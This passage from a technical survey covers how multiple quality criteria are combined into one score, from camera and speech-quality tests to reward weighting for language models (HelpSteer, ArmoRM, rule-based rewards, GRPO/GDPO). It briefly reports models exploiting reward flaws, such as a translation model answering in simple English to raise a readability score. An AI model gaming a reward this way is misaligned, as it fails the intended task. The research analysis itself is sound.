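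Wueller, whose company sells camera test equipment, also found phones that scored too well. Heavy sharpening gave one phone a texture score near the maximum, although much of its fine detail was missing. In low light, an iPhone 6s Plus kept at least as much detail as a Samsung S7 but got a much worse score. These errors are in the measurements, so a better combination rule would not correct them. Fry and colleagues describe a similar problem with noise. Test procedures measure it on plain grey patches, where noise reduction software works best, so they underestimate the noise in ordinary scenes. When an overall score doesn't match viewers' judgments, either the measurements or the combination rule could be the cause. To find out which, researchers need people to rate the separate criteria as well as overall quality.

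### Separate and overall ratings in P.835

ITU's Recommendation P.835 specifies a listening test for noise suppressors, which remove background noise from speech but can distort the voice. Listeners hear a recording in three parts. In one part they attend only to the speech and rate it from 5 (not distorted) to 1 (very distorted). In another they attend only to the background and rate it from 5 (not noticeable) to 1 (very intrusive). In the last part they rate overall quality, from excellent to bad. Testers vary whether listeners rate the speech or the background first.

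P.835 has no combination rule, but researchers can fit one to its ratings:

$$\text{Overall}=b_0+b_1\,\text{Speech}+b_2\,\text{Background}+b_3\,(\text{Speech}\times\text{Background})$$

The ratings are additive if $b_3$ is zero. Yi Hu and Philipos Loizou compared 13 speech enhancement methods in 2007 and fitted the additive model to the average ratings. The weights were about 0.57 for the speech score and about 0.37 for the background score, and the predictions correlated with the overall ratings at about 0.93.

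A correlation this high doesn't rule out an interaction. Noise suppressors often trade one fault for the other, so a test may contain few recordings in which both are severe or both are absent. An additive rule and an interacting one differ most on those recordings. The tester can include more of them by adding unprocessed clean speech and speech with deliberate noise and distortion.

The halo effect can also make an additive fit look better than it should, because the same listener gives all three scores. Testers can reduce this problem by having one group rate the criteria and another rate overall quality.

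### VMAF

VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which Netflix released in 2016, skips separate calibration. It takes several automatic measurements of a compressed video, covering how much visual information and detail survive and how much the picture moves, and learns from viewers' scores how to combine them. The combination has the form

$$\text{score}(x)=b+\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}$$

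where $x$ is the list of measurements for a new video and each $x_j$ is the list for a training video. Training sets $b$ and the weights $\alpha_j$, while $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training video's influence fades with distance. The effect of losing detail can therefore depend on how much the picture moves, without anyone specifying that interaction.

This flexibility is useful only where there are scores to learn from. For a video very different from all the training videos, every exponential is close to zero and the score approaches the constant $b$, whatever the video looks like. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists Netflix's public dataset as having 70 distorted videos made from nine originals, with two types of distortion. Good predictions on such data wouldn't show how a learned rule handles a third type.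 Netflix later released a version of VMAF that excludes gains from enhancement, because sharpening a video or raising its contrast could increase its score under the original version.

VMAF's formula has no separate interaction term, so its accuracy is not direct evidence of whether impairments are additive. In *Perceptual Quality Assessment of Immersive Images Considering Peripheral Vision Impact*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2018) tested compression and resolution separately and together. They showed images in virtual-reality headsets to 175 students and measured how far quality could drop in each part of the visual field before viewers noticed. One test varied compression at full resolution, another varied resolution without compression, and a third combined ten compression settings with four resolutions.

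Guo and colleagues report that the way tolerance for compression changes across the visual field does not depend on resolution. The predictions of a model based on this finding correlated above 0.92 with ratings of twelve other images. But the finding concerns when people notice a change, not how bad two obvious faults look together. The third test also measured a compression threshold at each resolution, never thresholds in both at once, because its design assumed that the two effects were separable.

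### A two-by-two listening test

The smallest joint test uses two impairments, each present or absent. Suppose listeners give four versions of a recording these average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale:

| | No distortion | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Noise | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Noise alone lowers the rating by 1.0 and distortion alone lowers it by 1.2, so an additive rule predicts 4.5 − 1.0 − 1.2 = 2.3 for the version with both. Listeners rate it 2.9, and the difference of 0.6 is the interaction. Adding distortion to a noisy recording therefore lowers its rating by only 0.6 points instead of 1.2, perhaps because the noise partly hides the distortion.

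If each version has 30 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8, each average has a standard error of 0.8/√30, or 0.146. The interaction uses all four averages, and their errors accumulate:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{4\times0.146^2}\approx0.29$$

So the interaction is about two standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 1.17. The same ratings give a much more precise estimate of the average effect of noise, which is the difference between the mean of the two quiet versions and the mean of the two noisy ones. That effect is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.146, so it is nearly five standard errors from zero.

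Detecting an interaction therefore requires four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of the same size. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify, and halving the size quadruples the number of ratings again. The table gives the total ratings needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

| Quantity to detect | Ratings in total |
|---|---|
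| Average effect of 0.6 | 56 |
| Interaction of 0.6 | 224 |
| Interaction of 0.3 | 896 |

A team can reduce these numbers by having each listener rate all four versions. Harsh listeners then lower every average equally, and their harshness cancels out of the interaction. If ratings by the same listener correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.29 to 0.21. But if listeners differ in how much noise bothers them, 30 ratings from ten listeners give a less precise estimate than 30 from 30 listeners.

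Whether these results are additive also depends on the scale. If the step from 2.9 to 3.3 counted as much as the step from 3.5 to 4.5, the four results would be additive. Converting the ratings with G.107's formula makes them less additive. Additivity on the $R$ scale predicts an average rating of 1.7 for the version with both faults, even further from the 2.9 that listeners gave. Four versions are too few to determine which scale is right. The double cancellation test described earlier works with any scale that preserves the ranking, but it requires at least three levels of each impairment.

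*Subjective assessment of impairment in scale-space-coded images*, by de Ridder and Majoor, used functional measurement alongside direct ratings. This method relies on larger grids. If distortion lowers the ratings by the same amount at every level of noise, the result supports both the additive rule and the rating scale. If it doesn't, either the rule or the scale may be wrong. Some failures are unavoidable because the scale has a lowest rating. Two impairments that each lower a rating of 4.5 by 2.5 points can't lower it by 5 points together.

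### Choosing joint tests when there are too many combinations

Testing all 45 pairs of ten criteria separately, at 224 ratings each, would take 10,080 ratings. Testing the criteria together takes far fewer, because every rating then provides information about every pair. Statisticians can choose 128 of the 1,024 two-level combinations so that the effect of each criterion and each pairwise interaction can be estimated separately. Rating each of these combinations twice takes 256 ratings and gives each interaction a standard error of 0.2.

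This design assumes that no three criteria interact as a group. It also tests 45 interactions, so about two would look significant by chance even if none existed. A typical combination sets half the criteria to their worse level, so many recordings would have about five faults and be rated near the bottom of the scale, which makes the design better suited to mild faults than severe ones.

A team with less money should first test pairs of criteria that have a known reason to interact. For example, noise can hide distortion, and Wueller notes that sharpening a noisy photograph makes the noise more visible. The team should also prioritize pairs in which both criteria can cause large losses, because even a strong interaction between criteria with small weights would hardly change the reward.

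A team can choose between two combination rules by testing outputs that the rules rank differently. For example, observers could compare an image that loses 6 JND to blur and 6 to noise with one that loses 10 JND to blur alone. Under a simple sum, the image with two faults is 2 JND worse, and about 9% of observers should choose it. Under Keelan's rule, it is 0.9 JND better, and about 74% should. With 30 observers, it would get about 3 votes under the sum and 22 under Keelan's rule. Distinguishing Keelan's rule from a fixed exponent of 2, which predicts 85%, is much harder and takes over a hundred observers. Results would also differ from these predictions if some observers especially dislike noise or blur.

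The two images should be fairly close in quality. Men and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people can't reliably judge differences larger than about 1.5 JND, while measuring very small differences requires large samples. They make small distortions easier to see by amplifying them, zooming in or flickering between images, and they collected over 1.7 million responses to test this approach on seven types of distortion. Amplification is risky in a joint test because, if large faults hide each other more than small ones do, as Keelan's rule implies, amplified faults will seem less additive than the originals.

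Testing random combinations of faults helps find problems nobody suspected. MDID, an image dataset that Men and colleagues list, has 80 versions of each of 20 photographs. Each version combines blur, a contrast change, compression and noise, each at one of four randomly chosen levels. Covering every combination of levels with both of the dataset's compression methods would take 512 versions of each photograph. A team can use a random sample to estimate the average error of a rule for combining ratings, but the sample will contain few examples of any particular combination of faults, so the team should deliberately add the most worrying ones.

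The underlying material has to vary as well. Hold-Geoffroy, Sunkavalli and colleagues (2017), in *A Perceptual Measure for Deep Single Image Camera Calibration*, inserted virtual objects into photographs using the wrong camera angle or field of view, often with several errors at once. With a sphere or a rounded toy rabbit, people couldn't pick out the correct version unless the field of view was wrong by at least 30 degrees. Someone who tested only those two objects would have concluded that errors in camera angle don't matter, alone or together.

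### What a passed test justifies

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the criteria are additive. If the estimated interaction in the listening test had been 0.2 instead of 0.6, it would not have been significant, but its confidence interval would have run from about −0.4 to 0.8. To justify an additive rule, the team should first decide how large an error it can accept and then show that the interaction is smaller than that. If the limit is 0.3 points and there is no true interaction, the team needs about 975 ratings for an 80% chance of showing this.

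Passing such a test justifies using the additive rule between the tested levels, for similar material and listeners, as long as quality changes smoothly. Beyond those levels, small errors can grow quickly. For example, if an interaction is proportional to the product of two impairments, an interaction of 0.2 at the tested levels becomes 1.8 when both impairments are three times as strong. Under Keelan's rule, two losses of 1 JND combine to 1.9 JND, so a test would need a very large sample to reject a simple sum, but at 6 JND each, the sum is too high by about 3 JND.

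Passing tests on every pair of faults doesn't justify predictions about three together. Suppose Keelan's rule is exactly right, and a team fits a model with single effects and pairwise interactions to images with one or two faults, each of which alone causes a loss of 6 JND. The model fits these images perfectly by subtracting 2.9 JND from the summed loss for each pair. For three faults, it subtracts that amount three times from 18 and predicts a loss of 9.2 JND, barely more than for two. The true loss is 11.5 JND.

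The conditions of use can also differ from those of the test. Wueller points out that observers calibrated the camera losses under one viewing condition, full-size images on a monitor, whereas most people look at photographs on their phones and many zoom in. Horvitz and Lengyel (1997), in *Perception, Attention, and Resources*, expect a fault in computer graphics to matter more when the viewer is looking at the part of the picture that contains it. Observers told to look for faults may therefore give larger losses than people watching normally.

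New processing methods can create faults that the original tests didn't cover. The current edition of the camera standard dates from 2023, and its developers are already revising it. According to IEEE's *Standard for Camera Perceptual Image Quality (CPIQ)* (2025), the working group is studying how people perceive sharpening and high-dynamic-range processing, which brings out detail in very bright and very dark areas. The group plans to score realism as well as quality, because IEEE believes existing measurements don't usually account for processing so strong that a photograph looks unreal.

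## Learning the weights from overall judgements

A team that has both criterion scores and overall judgements for the same outputs can look for the weights that best predict the overall judgements, instead of setting them by hand. It then needs fresh judgements to test the reward, because it used the original ones to choose the weights.

### PARADISE

An early example comes from telephone systems that answered spoken questions, for instance about train times. A system that asks callers to confirm every detail makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, and designers had no principled way to decide which mattered more. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction to set the weights. They define the performance of a conversation as

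$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success, which measures how often the details exchanged match the right ones, scaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means no errors. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding). $\mathcal N$ standardises each measure. Callers rate their satisfaction, and linear regression finds the weights that predict those ratings with the smallest squared error.

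The paper illustrates the method with invented data on 16 conversations, eight with each of two systems. Task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get −0.78, and together they explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction. System A completes its task more accurately, but it needs 27 repairs on average, compared with 10 for system B, so B scores higher overall. The final formula excludes the number of utterances, partly because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs.

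Walker and colleagues take the additive form from Keeney and Raiffa's theory. They assume additive independence because success and costs appear to satisfy it, but note that they might later need transformed scores or interaction terms, depending on the satisfaction data.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, first published in 2000, used such a formula as a reward. It describes ELVIS, an experimental system that read people their email over the phone. Regression on 219 conversations with 73 people gave

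$$0.27\,\text{Completion}+0.54\,\text{Recognition}-0.09\,\text{Interruptions}+0.15\,\text{Rejections}$$

Completion records whether callers thought they had finished the task, and recognition measures how well ELVIS understood their speech. Interruptions is the rate at which callers talked over ELVIS, and rejections is the rate at which ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and an average of 38% in conversations not used to fit it.

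Read literally, the last term rewards ELVIS for failing to understand people. But in the simple averages, one version of ELVIS had twice the rejection rate of another (8% against 4%) and lower satisfaction (25.0 against 28.9, on a scale from 8 to 40). A likely explanation is that the recognition score already penalizes rejections, and the positive weight offsets part of that penalty. When recognition is equally poor, callers may also prefer repeating themselves to having ELVIS act on a wrong guess.

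The learning algorithm used this score to choose how ELVIS should guide callers, summarise messages and read them out. Six new users then tried the learned policy in 18 conversations. Satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 during training, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). The rejection rate stayed at 5%, so the policy doesn't seem to have exploited the odd weight.

Such formulas don't always transfer to other systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which a formula fitted to one system varied widely in accuracy when applied to others. The method also failed to distinguish between different groups of users.

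### What correlation does to the fitted weights

The PARADISE example could have kept the number of utterances instead of the number of repairs. Fitted to the same 16 conversations, that formula gives task success a weight of 0.23 and utterances a weight of −0.81, and it explains 87% of the variance instead of 92%. Its predictions correlate at 0.96 with those of the original formula, although it gives task success little more than half as much weight.

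For two standardised criteria with correlation $\rho$, $n$ ratings and unexplained variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of each fitted weight is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The last factor is the variance inflation factor. The team needs to multiply its number of ratings by this factor to estimate a weight as precisely as it could with uncorrelated criteria.

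| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |

With more than two criteria, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of a criterion's variance that all the others together can predict. In the PARADISE data, the utterance count has a factor of about 6 based on its correlation with repairs alone, and about 9 when task success is included. When the judgements are choices between two outputs, the relevant correlation is between the differences in criterion scores within each pair.

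Suppose the true worth of an answer is 0.6 times its accuracy plus 0.2 times its clarity, the two criteria correlate at 0.95, and a team has 200 overall ratings with a noise variance of 1. The standard error of each weight is 0.23, so the fitted weight on clarity is negative about 19% of the time. The team can estimate the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference, because most answers are good on both criteria or bad on both.

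The fit could therefore plausibly give accuracy a weight of 0.85 and clarity a weight of −0.05. On similar answers, its predictions would correlate at 0.995 with the true worth. But between two equally accurate answers, the reward would favour the less clear one. A test on a random sample of similar answers would barely reveal this, because few of them differ in clarity while being equally accurate.

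Noisy criterion scores cause a different error, which more data doesn't remove. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates how reliable a single rater's scores are in HelpSteer2, and finds 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. Suppose two criteria with these reliabilities matter equally, their true levels correlate at 0.5, and their noise is independent. Regression on single ratings then gives the more reliable criterion about three times as much weight per point as the other. Averaging three raters' scores reduces the ratio to about two. These weights are right for predicting judgements from equally noisy scores, but they misrepresent how much people value each criterion, and they stop being the best predictors if the team improves its measurements.

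A fitted reward can also give weight to a feature that people don't care about. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) study this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks such as a robot arm reaching for a target. They defined a true reward, generated preferences from it and trained reward models on those preferences. The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences with very little error, yet policies trained on them could earn low true reward. Noise in the preferences made this worse, as did irrelevant features that correlated with the true cause of the preferences. Training led the policies into situations that were rare in the comparisons, where the irrelevant features and the true cause were no longer correlated.

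Tien and colleagues could tell a wrong explanation from a right one because they knew the true reward. A team that has only human judgements can't tell them apart by measuring accuracy on similar data.

### Weights for the HelpSteer attributes

The first widely used versions for language models had the same problem with correlated criteria. In 2024, NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the five HelpSteer2 attributes and combined three of them:

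$$\text{Goodness}=0.65\,\text{Helpfulness}+0.8\,\text{Correctness}+0.45\,\text{Coherence}$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated the preferred from the rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Scores on that benchmark therefore can't serve as an independent test of the weights.

Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in the human ratings, which gives a variance inflation factor of about 9. Swapping the weights on these two attributes would produce a score that correlates at 0.999 with the original, if one leaves out coherence. Moving all the weight on correctness to helpfulness would still leave a correlation of 0.98. The weights of 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.8 on correctness are therefore weak evidence that correctness matters more, especially since helpfulness is itself an overall rating.

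*HelpSteer2-Preference* later found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench (about 93%) than one that used the HelpSteer attributes (92.4%). Training the helpfulness model further on pairwise choices raised its score to 93.7%, so adding a second kind of overall judgement helped more than adding the separate attributes.

Wang and colleagues also used the goodness score as a reward. Training on it raised a policy's rating on MT Bench, a helpfulness test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 7.96 to 8.13. But the policy's score on TruthfulQA, which they used to measure correctness, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect this happened because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the fall isn't clear evidence against the weights.

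For its larger Nemotron-4 340B reward model, NVIDIA published weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The negative weight on verbosity is compatible with its slightly positive correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, because a weight describes the effect of one attribute when the others stay fixed. The weight may be negative because extra words that add no content annoy people. It could also be partly an artefact, since complex answers tend to be long and the opposite weights on complexity and verbosity partly cancel. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

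### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are the same whether a user asks for help with algebra or with a poison. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, vary the weights with the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores learned from eight datasets, and a small network uses the prompt to assign each score a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training adjusts this network to predict the preferred response in ten sets of pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

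Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias towards long answers. The developers therefore corrected each score $r_i$ before weighting it:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. This treats the whole association between quality and length as bias. If longer answers in that dataset are better partly because they include something users need, the correction penalises that content too. The corrected score may also still correlate with verbosity on other data.

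ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. It scored higher than the Bradley–Terry model on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). The comparison doesn't show how much the 19 scores, the prompt-dependent weights and the verbosity correction each contributed to these differences.

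For any one prompt, ArmoRM's reward is still a weighted sum. It can give safety more weight when the request is dangerous, but it can't make the value of clarity depend on whether the answer is accurate.

### Fitting weights to written rules

OpenAI used learned weights to enforce a written safety policy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

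$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and the $\phi_i$ come from the estimated probabilities. To find the weights, the developers had a model write responses of known quality, such as a polite refusal, a preachy refusal and a response with forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that better responses earned more total reward than worse ones by a margin. With so few weights, the fit takes minutes on a laptop.

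In their tests, the method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances avoiding unsafe answers against avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback. The intended objective is the designers' written policy rather than raters' preferences. Writing the responses to order also lets the designers independently vary features that usually occur together, such as refusing and lecturing. But the weights compensate for the scale and biases of a particular helpfulness model, so the team has to refit them if it replaces that model.

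### One network for overall and separate scores

Pairwise choices are cheaper to collect than ratings on several attributes. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on both kinds of data. The network has one output for overall preference and others for the separate attributes. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry error on the choices plus the squared error on the ratings. The two datasets don't need to contain the same responses.

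The attribute scores improved most. Adding 40,000 pairwise comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings used for training raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter model's attribute scores from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench. The overall score of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 64.2 to 71.0.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised policies against these rewards and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. When the prompts differed from the training data, the scores rose steadily under the jointly trained rewards. For selecting the best of many responses, averaging a separately trained overall model and attribute model gave worse results than the overall model alone, because the weak attribute model limited the performance of the average.

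They offer a theorem to explain why the overall score is nearly as good a reward as a mixture of both outputs. If preferred responses tend to have higher attribute scores, then, under some technical conditions,

$$\text{average attribute score}\ \ge\ c\times\text{overall score}-\varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. However, raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the average itself rises, and a good average can hide a very low score on one attribute. The method also produces no combination rule. It gives a better overall score and better attribute scores, but a designer who wants to know how much accuracy the overall score trades for clarity still has to test it.

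### Giving less weight to rules with high entropy

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets weights from the distribution of each rule's scores, without using any overall judgements. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. The entropy of rule $k$'s ratings is $H_k=-\sum_z p_z\log p_z$, where $p_z$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are evenly spread. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules.

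The method therefore sets

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

With natural logarithms, a rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another gets almost twice the weight of a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench safety comparisons that each weighting got right for two starting models.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX-Llama3-8B |
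|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three draws) | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Learned, depending on the prompt | 86.0 | – |
| Entropy-based | 88.5 | 83.1 |

With the first model, the entropy-based weights got about 22 more of RewardBench's 740 safety comparisons right than equal weights did. About 17 of those 22 came from one of the five safety tasks.

However, an accurate rule can have high entropy. A perfect yes-or-no rule would pass every preferred response and fail every rejected one. Half its ratings would be passes, which is the highest entropy a yes-or-no rule can have, so the method would give it the lowest weight. Li and colleagues prove that training gives little weight to a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher, but that result concerns uninformative ratings, not evenly spread ones. The link between entropy and accuracy is an observation from language models'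 ratings on ten safety rules. The formula also ignores correlation between rules, so two copies of the same rule would both get full weight.

### The case for equal weights

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that it is hard to find weights that predict better than equal weights. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares predictions from equally weighted standardised variables with predictions from regression weights tested on new cases. The table gives the correlation of each set of predictions with the actual outcomes.

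| Prediction | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The two student samples had only about 100 people each, so the regressions partly fitted noise. Equal weights have no estimation error. Regression did better than equal weights on the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients.

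Howard Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) argues that equal weights usually lose little accuracy if the variables all point in the same direction. The argument is stronger when the variables are correlated. If two standardised criteria correlate at 0.9, a sum that gives one of them three times the weight of the other correlates at 0.993 with a plain sum. This fits the results on PointRubric described earlier, where learned weights usually beat equal weights but often by only a few questions.

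The argument for equal weights has several conditions. Someone has to know which direction is better on each criterion, which is unclear for verbosity. The scores have to be on comparable scales, and duplicate criteria still count twice. The choice of weights matters much more if the criteria trade off against each other, as noise and distortion do in noise suppressors. When two criteria correlate at −0.5, a sum weighted 3:1 correlates at only 0.76 with an equally weighted sum. Equal weights are also unsuitable when one criterion should dominate, as when a designer cares far more about safety than about tone, even if there is little data for learning the weights.

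Dawes and Wainer wrote about predicting people's outcomes in settings where nobody was optimising against the formula. When the formula is used as a reward, training can push the policy towards outputs on which equal weights and the correct weights disagree.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to collect judgements on outputs where the criteria conflict, such as an accurate but muddled answer and a clear but wrong one. If the differences in two criterion scores correlate at 0.9, 1,000 comparisons estimate each weight only about as precisely as 190 comparisons with uncorrelated differences. Only a minority of the HUMAINE comparisons involved such conflicts, so a team would have to search for suitable outputs or have them written.

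If the team selects pairs in which strongly correlated criteria conflict, it assumes that people make the same trade-offs in these unusual pairs as in ordinary ones. Many of the apparent conflicts are rating errors, so the team can have different people score the selected outputs again and use only the new scores in the fit.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. In the earlier example, the fitted weights were 0.85 and −0.05 when the true ones were 0.6 and 0.2. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, a form of ridge regression, would change the fitted weights to 0.53 and 0.23. This hardly changes their sum, which the data determine well, but shrinks the difference between them by two thirds. The method assumes that correlated criteria should have similar weights, which is reasonable for two measures of accuracy but not for accuracy and length.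 A team with good reasons for its declared weights can instead penalise departures from them.

Sign constraints forbid weights that make no sense, such as a negative weight on clarity. In the same example, the constraint would give accuracy a weight of 0.80 and clarity a weight of 0, so the reward would ignore clarity instead of penalizing it. The constraint also assumes that improving on a criterion never makes an output worse, which is false for the reader who dislikes a wrong answer more when it is clearly written.

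For that reader, the team needs an interaction term, accuracy times clarity, like the product of speech and background scores in the formula for P.835 ratings. The team has to assume that the effect of clarity changes linearly with accuracy, and it needs enough answers of every kind to estimate the term. Only 5% of the invented answers in the skewed batch described earlier are clear but wrong, so estimating the interaction there takes 2.8 times as many ratings as in the balanced batch.

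Leaving out the interaction term makes the weights depend on which answers the team collected. For this reader, clarity adds 1 to an accurate answer and subtracts 1 from an inaccurate one, so a weighted sum fitted to the balanced batch gives clarity a weight of 0. Provided clarity is equally common among accurate and inaccurate answers, the fitted weight would be 0.8 if 90% of the answers were accurate and −0.8 if only 10% were, even though the reader's preferences hadn't changed.

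## What fixed weights do when rewards are correlated

Suppose a team gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.5. The simplest interpretation is that one point of accuracy is worth two points of clarity. But training algorithms rescale scores, and some ways of rescaling change this exchange rate. Even if the rate stays the same, correlation between the two scores can make both criteria improve at nearly the same speed, and researchers disagree about whether that needs correcting.

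### Adding first or normalising first

With several rewards, developers usually add them before GRPO compares the outputs, so output *i* gets the total

$$R_i=\sum_k w_k\,r_{ik}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is its reward on criterion *k*. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. This rescales every criterion by the same factor, so the declared exchange rate stays intact. But a reward that varies a lot can account for nearly all the differences between outputs. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give the example of two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. With equal weights, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

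The same paper shows a serious failure in English-to-Japanese translation. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability varied more, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English.

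Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to normalise each reward before adding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at NVIDIA with a second normalisation at the end:

$$A_i^{\text{GDPO}}=\text{BN}\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward *k* among the answers to one prompt. BN rescales the totals across the whole batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

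Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards information. If two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and the first answer fails both, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer passes one or both. When the second answer passes both, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in their experiments. On tool calling, where a model has to choose a software function and fill in its arguments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another small model, trained to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, solved 29.4% of AIME competition problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. Before training, it had solved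 29.8% but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. *CorrGRPO* reports a smaller difference on coding, where the two methods' average pass rates were within 0.2 percentage points for three of four model sizes and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest.

A drawback of normalising each score before combining them is that the relative weight of the criteria can vary from prompt to prompt. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 among the answers to one prompt and clarity has one of 0.02, GDPO weights a point of accuracy by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and a point of clarity by 0.5/0.02 = 25. A point of clarity then counts ten times as much as a point of accuracy, although the declared weights make it count half as much. The text-to-speech developers mentioned earlier did not normalise their scores separately for this reason.

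GDPO can also give different advantages to answers with equal weighted sums. Suppose each of four answers meets exactly one of three equally weighted criteria. Two meet the first criterion, one meets the second and one meets the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of 0. GDPO gives −0.13 to the two answers that meet the first criterion and 0.13 to the others, again before the batch step. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, treats this distinction as useful information that GRPO discards. The distinction may help a policy learn to meet a criterion it rarely meets. But if the declared weights are the intended objective, the four answers are equally good and there is no reason to favor any of them.

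Neither order guarantees that changing a weight changes the policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length limit from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Staying within the limit was so much easier than solving the problems that the policy did so at all three weights. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also makes the two rewards correlate.

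### What correlation does to the sum

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normalised scores for accuracy and clarity, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The covariance of the weighted sum $T=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$ with the accuracy score is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,z_1)=w_1\mathrm{Var}(z_1)+w_2\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,z_2)=w_1+\rho w_2$$

and in the same way its covariance with the clarity score is $w_2+\rho w_1$. With more criteria, each other criterion adds its weight times its correlation:

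$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,z_k)=w_k+\sum_{j\ne k}w_j\rho_{jk}$$

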